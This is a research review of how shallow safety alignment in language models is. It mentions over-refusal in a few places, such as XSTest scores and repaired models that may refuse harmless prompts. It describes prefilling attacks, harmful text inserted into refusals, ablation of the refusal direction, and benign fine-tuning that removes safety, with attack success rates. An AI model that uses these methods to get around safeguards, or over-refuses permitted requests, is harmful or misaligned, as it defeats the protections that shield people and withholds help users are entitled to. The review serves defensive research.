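In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the response, a pattern they called shallow alignment. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once the opening is written for it, so training can produce refusals by changing only the opening. Prefilling directly exploits this shallowness. The finding is the clearest support from real models for the wording explanation.

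Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models, a measure of how much their predictions differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

Bach and colleagues attribute this to gradient concentration. An early token influences every later prediction, so its position receives a training signal from many parts of the loss, while a late token influences few predictions and its signal travels through a longer context. They also listed the tokens that the base model still favored more than the aligned model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that safety training changes style as well as content. Some of those differences may come from the mismatch in model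 versions, because the analysis compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model.

In a causal test, the researchers lowered the scores of every token that the base model favored while the aligned model was writing. A prefilling attack with four tokens then succeeded 0.2 percent of the time instead of 47.5 percent, and most general abilities hardly changed. As with the scaled-up weights, amplifying a small existing difference was enough to block the attack. The test doesn't show that formatting was responsible, since the change wasn't limited to formatting tokens.

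*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. After "I'm sorry, but I", the next words of a refusal are easy to predict, so the model learns very little from them.

The same tendency also keeps harmful answers going. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions of both refusals and harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues exploited this by inserting a short piece of a harmful answer into the middle of a refusal and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75 percent of the time against the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models they tested.

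They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat with three forms of refusal imitation. The table gives attack success rates in percent when the attacker supplied 25 harmful tokens.

| Refusals placed after | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| A harmful opening | 3.8 | 18.4 |
| Harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5 | 2.7 |

The model learned to break off a harmful opening, and this partly carried over to the other position. It had therefore learned something more general than an opening phrase, but its protection still depended on where the harmful text appeared.

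### Does penalizing the whole answer go deeper?

Lyu and colleagues argue that DPO does not avoid shallow alignment, even though its penalty applies to every token of a harmful answer. They prove that predictions late in an answer stay close to the base model's under both imitation and DPO, because the gradient on a nearly certain token is close to zero whether training raises or lowers its probability.

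Two of the proof's conditions weaken it as an argument about penalties. It assumes that late tokens have probabilities near 1, but the measured averages were around 0.5, where gradient ascent still pushes substantially. It also limits the learning rate and number of steps so that late predictions can't move far. With more training, gradient ascent pushes harder as a harmful token becomes less likely, so a penalty on late tokens may work slowly at first and then faster.

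The argument does not apply to the unlikelihood loss, because that loss acts most strongly on the predictable tokens that the other losses barely affect. None of these studies tested the unlikelihood loss for this purpose.

Another weakness of DPO is that it scales the updates for all tokens in a pair of responses by the same weight. If the first few tokens separate the refusal from the harmful answer by a wide enough margin, that weight shrinks, and the updates for all the later tokens shrink too.

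Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how far DPO actually reaches. They used three models from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, so nearly all the protection had to come from the new training. For each token of 200 held-out harmful answers, they calculated

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

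Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO averaged 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. DPO's effect therefore extends well beyond the opening. But prefilling still succeeded 34 to 60 percent of the time, down from 82 to 89 percent before training.

Their own method sorts the training pairs from easy to hard, trains in three stages and replaces the reference model after each stage. The average rose to 9.0, which corresponds to a factor of about 8,000, and prefilling succeeded 15 to 29 percent of the time. Replacing the reference model resets the DPO margin to zero, which restores the full weight. This could explain part of the gain but not all of it, because ordering the pairs also helped when the reference model was fixed.

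In the ripple-effect study, DPO with a small $\beta$ cut token probabilities far more, and prefilling never succeeded. The comparison is only correlational, and the models and data differ, but it suggests that penalizing the whole answer can prevent shallow alignment if the penalty is strong enough, and that ordinary DPO settings often make it too weak.

Depth alone doesn't show that a concept was suppressed, since a strong penalty could act on the style of harmful answers at every position. Kumar and colleagues report no measurements on harmless answers in the same style. Their behavioral results fit concept suppression better. On kinds of harm that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts, the model responded harmfully 29.7 percent of the time after standard DPO and 7.5 percent after the staged method. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero, so the model still answered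 almost all harmless prompts that used alarming words.

### The refusal direction

Refusal itself has a simple internal form. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues removed from each hidden state the part that points along the refusal direction $r$, the average difference between a model's states on harmful and harmless requests. With $\hat r$ as $r$ scaled to length 1,

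$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Removing $r$ made chat models give unsafe answers, although they had previously refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests. These interventions show that refusals of many different requests causally depend on a shared feature. This helps explain why refusal imitation can carry over to new topics. It also explains why the protection is fragile, since an attack that switches off this feature works for every topic.

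A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals based on a lack of ability or information. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which the study attributes to a shared core of refusal features, with other features shaping the style of each kind. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who describe refusal as a cone containing many directions, each able to control it.

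Jailbreaks seem to act on this feature. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that hidden states pointed less strongly along the refusal direction when a jailbreak disguised the request. This finding is correlational, but they based a training method on it. While training a model to imitate refusals, they randomly removed the refusal direction at some layers and token positions and started some responses with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to refuse anyway. Across four model families and six attacks, this reduced attack success by about 95 percent without penalizing harmful completions.

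Xie and colleagues also report that removing the refusal direction bypasses existing defenses, including the penalty-based Circuit Breaker. A penalty added to a chat model may therefore still rely on the refusals the model already learned. ORPO's small penalty probably does too, since it left refusal directions similar to those produced by plain imitation.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* describes experiments by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Intervening on the two directions had different effects. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

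This differs from the artificial-language study, where successful jailbreaks looked like safe inputs. The two findings can both be true, because some jailbreaks hide the harm and others only block the refusal. More examples of harmful requests might help against the first kind, but the second kind requires a stronger link between the harm the model already detects and what it writes.

Plain refusal imitation trains the link between representing a request as harmful and refusing it, but mainly at the start of the reply. Refusal should therefore carry over to new topics that the model already represents as harmful, and fail when a disguised request or a prefilled opening prevents the refusal from starting. The results on unseen topics roughly match this. Placing refusals after harmful text, or removing the refusal direction during training, extends the link to more situations.

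Penalizing harmful completions gives the model another chance to stop, because the answer itself reveals the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some support for this. Its linear probes separated harmful from harmless responses more easily as the responses grew longer. But the signal was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer.

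A penalty on harmful completions acts at their ordinary tokens, where training may pick up on wording and style more easily than on a faint signal of harm. It is therefore uncertain whether the penalty protects against the same content when it is encoded or written in an unfamiliar style. Removing the refusal direction from two matched models, one trained to imitate refusals and one trained with the penalty, would show how much of that protection does not depend on refusal.

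## What further fine-tuning undoes

People who build on a chat model often fine-tune it again, for example on customer-service dialogues or math problems, and even harmless data can weaken its safety training. The effects of safety data used during pretraining survived this better than those of refusals added at the end. But developers usually add safety training late, so the question is whether the effects of penalizing harmful answers at that stage last longer than those of imitating refusals.

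### Why either method might fade

Safety training usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so later training can reverse the effect without moving them far. The knowledge behind a harmful answer also tends to remain in the model, as the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 did after DPO. Ordinary training data consists almost entirely of answers that do what the user asked. Training on them makes helpful openings such as "Here are" more likely, and some of that carries over to harmful requests.

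Imitated refusals seem more vulnerable to further fine-tuning than penalties do, because they depend heavily on the first few words of the response. A penalty also lowers the probability of words later in a harmful answer, and harmless training data contains no such answers to make those words likely again. But harmful and harmless instructions share features, so training on harmless ones could still partly reverse the penalty's effect.

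### One hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of safety training in the same way. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 safety examples, another to imitate about 10,000 refusals written by GPT-4o, and a third with DPO. They then fine-tuned each version on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

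| Added safety training | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Imitation, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| Imitation, about 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0 | 66.96 | 67.88 |

DPO did not make safety last through further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the DPO run scored between the two imitation runs, which were 26 points apart. After 5,000 examples, DPO and the larger imitation run were nearly tied.

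The collapse was also sudden. With the settings Guo and colleagues give for their main experiments, 100 examples amount to only 25 updates. Increasing this to 5,000 examples, or 1,250 updates, added less than one point for DPO.

However, the later fine-tuning was harsh enough to damage the model's general knowledge. For the model trained on 10,000 refusals, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.1 to 47.2 percent after 100 examples and to 27.6 percent after 5,000, barely better than guessing. When the researchers trained only a small adapter instead of all the parameters, attack success rose to 11.0 percent after 100 examples and 31.2 percent after 5,000, and the MMLU score did not fall. They report no adapter run for the DPO model. A developer who fine-tunes more gently may therefore lose much less safety than the table suggests, at least at first.

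### An explanation for the sudden collapse

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly connects a model's recognition of harm to refusal. They call this connection routing, and they think ordinary fine-tuning disrupts it but leaves the recognition intact.

Part of the evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. A step of length $d$ in the most sensitive direction changes the model's predictions by about $\lambda d^2/2$, where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity. In one part of the final layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised $\lambda$ 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

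This rise may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore tend to have a higher $\lambda$, whatever internal change made it stop.

In another experiment, internal states were copied from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the reply. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. Hardly any computation follows that layer, so copying its state almost had to restore the safe model's prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that the damage began there, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) places the strongest damage in the middle-to-late layers.

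There is better evidence that the ability to recognize harm survives fine-tuning. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for the model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for the one trained on 256 examples. The phrase is the same for every request, so it can't supply knowledge of what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a similar result for Gemma-2-9B. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid safety training meant to work beyond the opening words of a reply, but a linear probe could still detect harm. When the probe was used to trigger refusals, the model refused more than 99 percent of the time after 1,000 steps of this fine-tuning, even when attackers supplied the first 100 tokens of the answer.

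Safety was also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They don't report whether the repaired models over-refuse. In the Arabic experiments, a few steps of training on refusals alone made several models refuse most harmless prompts, so some of the recovery may be indiscriminate refusal. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of general ability would not detect this.

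Another explanation is that the loss of safety comes from particular training examples whose gradients favor compliance with harmful requests. To test this, the researchers chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on them still raised attack success on the model trained with 10,000 refusals to 54.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for random examples. Examples chosen by a second method raised it to 70.6 percent. Screening harmless data this way doesn't seem to offer much protection.

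### Whether the two models started equally safe

The imitation and DPO models both started with an attack success rate of zero, but that doesn't show how close either model was to failing. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are 5 in one model and 15 in another, so both refuse more than 99 percent of the time. If later training lowers both by 7, the first model refuses only 12 percent of the time, while the second still refuses more than 99.9 percent.

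Imitation also used five passes through the data to DPO's two, and a learning rate 20 times as high. Guo and colleagues don't report the number of preference pairs, how far each method moved the parameters, or the probability of harmful answers after DPO. The original model complied with only 6.2 percent of the requests, so even a weak penalty might have reduced compliance to zero.

The amount of safety data also matters. In *LoX* (2025), a model's attack success rate after math fine-tuning was 33 percent when its safety training had used 22,500 examples and 15 percent when it had used 65,600.

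The comparison is therefore good evidence that reaching zero with DPO does not guarantee durable safety. It is weaker evidence about penalties as strong as those in the ripple-effect study, which made harmful answers far less probable. The effects of such penalties might last longer, but the only DPO figures here come from one run with a weaker penalty.

### Fixed refusals and responses to the request

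The content of refusals may affect how well the behavior survives further fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They suspected that a model learns a stock phrase like this as a habit with little connection to the meaning of the request.

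To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Their gradient norms were similarly large, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence. Safe responses written for each request had a gradient norm of only 7.3, so the model needed a much smaller update to produce them.

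The researchers then compared fixed refusals with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to AdvBench requests before and after continued fine-tuning, for two of the models they trained by imitation.

| Model and safety responses | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
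| Qwen2.5-7B, explanations | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B, explanations | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |

The models trained on explanations were safer after further fine-tuning, but they had also been safer before it. On Qwen, they lost slightly more safety than the models trained on fixed refusals. A third model, trained on a different dataset, gave clearer evidence that explanations help preserve safety. Further fine-tuning raised harmfulness by 38.0 points in the version trained on fixed refusals and by 25.5 points in the version trained on explanations.

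Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to DPO, choosing preferred responses from the model's own safe and helpful replies, and report that this improved retention too. They used imitation on pretrained models and DPO on models that already followed instructions, so their results can't show which objective's effects last longer. The results do suggest that a developer can improve retention with either objective by changing the responses the model is trained to imitate or prefer.

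### Whether safety has its own directions

If safety had its own directions in a model's parameter space, a developer could stop later training from changing the parameters along them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They subtracted a model's weights before alignment from its weights afterward and found the main directions of the change. For each weight matrix, let the columns of $U_k$ be the $k$ most important of these directions. A later update $\Delta$ then splits into two parts:

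$$\Delta = U_k U_k^\top \Delta + (I - U_k U_k^\top)\Delta$$

The first part lies along the alignment directions, and the second is everything else. If those directions were specific to safety, removing the first part should reduce harmful behavior without affecting what the model learned about an ordinary task.

Researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 percent math problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. This lowered the models' math ability along with their harmfulness.

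Keeping only the alignment directions also preserved more of both kinds of learning than keeping random ones. With all directions kept, math training raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 13 to 36 percent, and harmful training raised its harm score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. With half the directions kept, accuracy was 25 percent for the main alignment directions and 22 to 23 percent for random ones, and the harm score was 3.51 for the alignment directions and about 3.35 for random ones. Any training seems to have a relatively large effect along the alignment directions.

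Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates from different kinds of training. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with math training than with the original alignment. If alignment and harmful training both acted mainly on a separate set of safety directions, harmful fine-tuning would probably overlap more with alignment than with math training.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight experiments on Llama 3.2 1B after safety training with DPO on 10,000 examples and found the same patterns. DPO's penalty therefore didn't confine safety to a separate part of this small model's weights. They did not compare how much safety survived after DPO and after imitation, so the results don't show which lasts longer.

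Their conclusion is compatible with the work on the refusal direction, which studied the internal states of fixed models, and with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals are sensitive to relatively few directions in the weights. Ordinary tasks may use those same directions, which would make the directions hard to protect without also blocking useful learning.

### How much retraining brings knowledge back

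Some penalties are meant to remove knowledge, and later training can test whether they did. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used several unlearning methods to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from the open model Yi-6B, then briefly retrained it on the same material. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after 100 successive unlearning requests and after this retraining.

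| Method and learning rate | Removed material: original → unlearned → relearned | Other material: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, high | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| NPO, moderate | 78.9 → 51.0 → 82.7 | 65.5 → 52.3 → 65.5 |
| NPO, high | 78.9 → 37.8 → 57.0 | 65.5 → 37.9 → 45.6 |

Gradient ascent at the moderate learning rate seemed to have destroyed the model, but relearning restored almost everything. At six times that rate, gradient ascent did destroy the model. In the main experiments, training on as little as 10 percent of the removed material restored performance. Training on unrelated text also restored some performance, but more slowly.

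Accuracy straight after unlearning was a poor predictor of which models would recover, and the average shift in internal states was a better one. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the removed material was below 10 percent at both the moderate and high rates, but the shift was about 12 at the moderate rate and 133 at the high rate. After relearning, the shift fell to about 1 at the moderate rate but stayed above 100 at the high rate.

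Xu and colleagues found one possible exception, in which gradient ascent changed only the most influential parameters and a retain set protected other material. Accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent and recovered only to 46.9 percent after relearning. However, the relearning used other material that the model was supposed to keep, which is an easier test to pass than retraining on the removed text itself. Even after relearning, the model had lost about seven points on the other material.

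None of these experiments involved refusals or harmful requests. But a penalty designed only to stop harmful answers usually leaves the underlying facts in the model, so further fine-tuning should reverse it at least as easily as a penalty designed to remove those facts.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation can remove knowledge more durably. It trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. If the teacher has unlearned something and the student starts with random parameters, the student has no hidden knowledge to recover.

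Researchers tested this in 2025 by making models forget Korean but keep English, or forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With each of three unlearning methods, the students relearned the removed skill more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained from scratch on filtered data. The relearning test was demanding, with up to 500 training steps at the most effective of nine learning rates, and 8 million tokens for language.

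The same researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never learned the removed skill. The fine-tuned model still relearned the skill much faster than the other model learned it. Models that behave alike can therefore respond very differently to further training, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of durability.

A full distillation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's parameters and then using distillation to repair the model. More noise required more training but made relearning slower. The method also made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, but they had trouble restoring the model's general ability.

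The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned, because a student can learn whatever remains in the teacher's probabilities. This may favor penalties over refusal imitation. A teacher that has only imitated refusals still gives high probabilities to the later words of a harmful answer, and a student trained on such text would probably learn to do the same. The experiments did not compare the two kinds of teacher.

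### Suppressed concepts return in image models

Image generators have the same problem. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning FLUX.1, a commercial-grade open model, for 2,000 steps on pictures of Pokémon. Artists' signatures appeared in 3 percent of the model's images before this training and 25 percent afterward, although the training pictures contained none. FLUX.1's developer has not published its safety methods, so it is not known what had suppressed the signatures.

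The researchers had more control over Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model. They used two concept-removal methods, ESD and SDD, to suppress nudity, then fine-tuned the model on three sets of anime-style pictures they had checked for nudity. The table gives the percentage of images showing exposed body parts, which was 56.5 percent for the original model. Each run here used adapters for both the safety training and the later fine-tuning.

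| Removal method | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the safety adapter detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

Nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the new drawing style. The researchers suggest that the new adapter first learned to reverse the safety adapter. To prevent this, they detached the safety adapter, fine-tuned the model without it, and attached it again afterward. This worked much better, but it requires whoever fine-tunes the model to reattach the safety adapter.

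Kim and colleagues also found that Vincent van Gogh's painting style, which had been suppressed, partly returned. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after harmless fine-tuning, describes a similar loss of safety as "silent", because output quality often held steady or improved while harmful output returned. These results show that concepts can return without appearing in the new training data. They don't show whether penalties outlast refusal imitation, because image models don't refuse in words.

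### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would start from one model and train one copy with each method until both were equally safe. It would have to measure safety on disguised requests and under prefilling as well as on plain requests, because two models can both score zero on plain requests and still differ on the others. Both copies should also be equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, one copy's safety may last longer only because its training changed the model more. Both should then be fine-tuned further on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

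None of these studies meets all three conditions. Guo and colleagues come closest. Their models scored equally on plain requests and apparently received the same later training, but they did not match or report how far each method moved the model. Xu and colleagues measured internal distance and used the same relearning procedure, but they compared unlearning methods with one another and did not include a model trained to imitate refusals. The erasure study by Li, Li and colleagues matched starting refusal rates and later training well, but both of its models were trained with penalties.

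Distance from the starting model is hard to match because it can be measured in more than one way. Two updates of the same size can affect behavior very differently, and equal changes in behavior can leave different amounts of knowledge in the model. A practical solution would be to train models with each method at several strengths, then plot the safety that remains after further fine-tuning against both safety before fine-tuning and distance from the starting model. If penalties preserved more safety than imitation at every matched point, that would be good evidence that their effects last longer.
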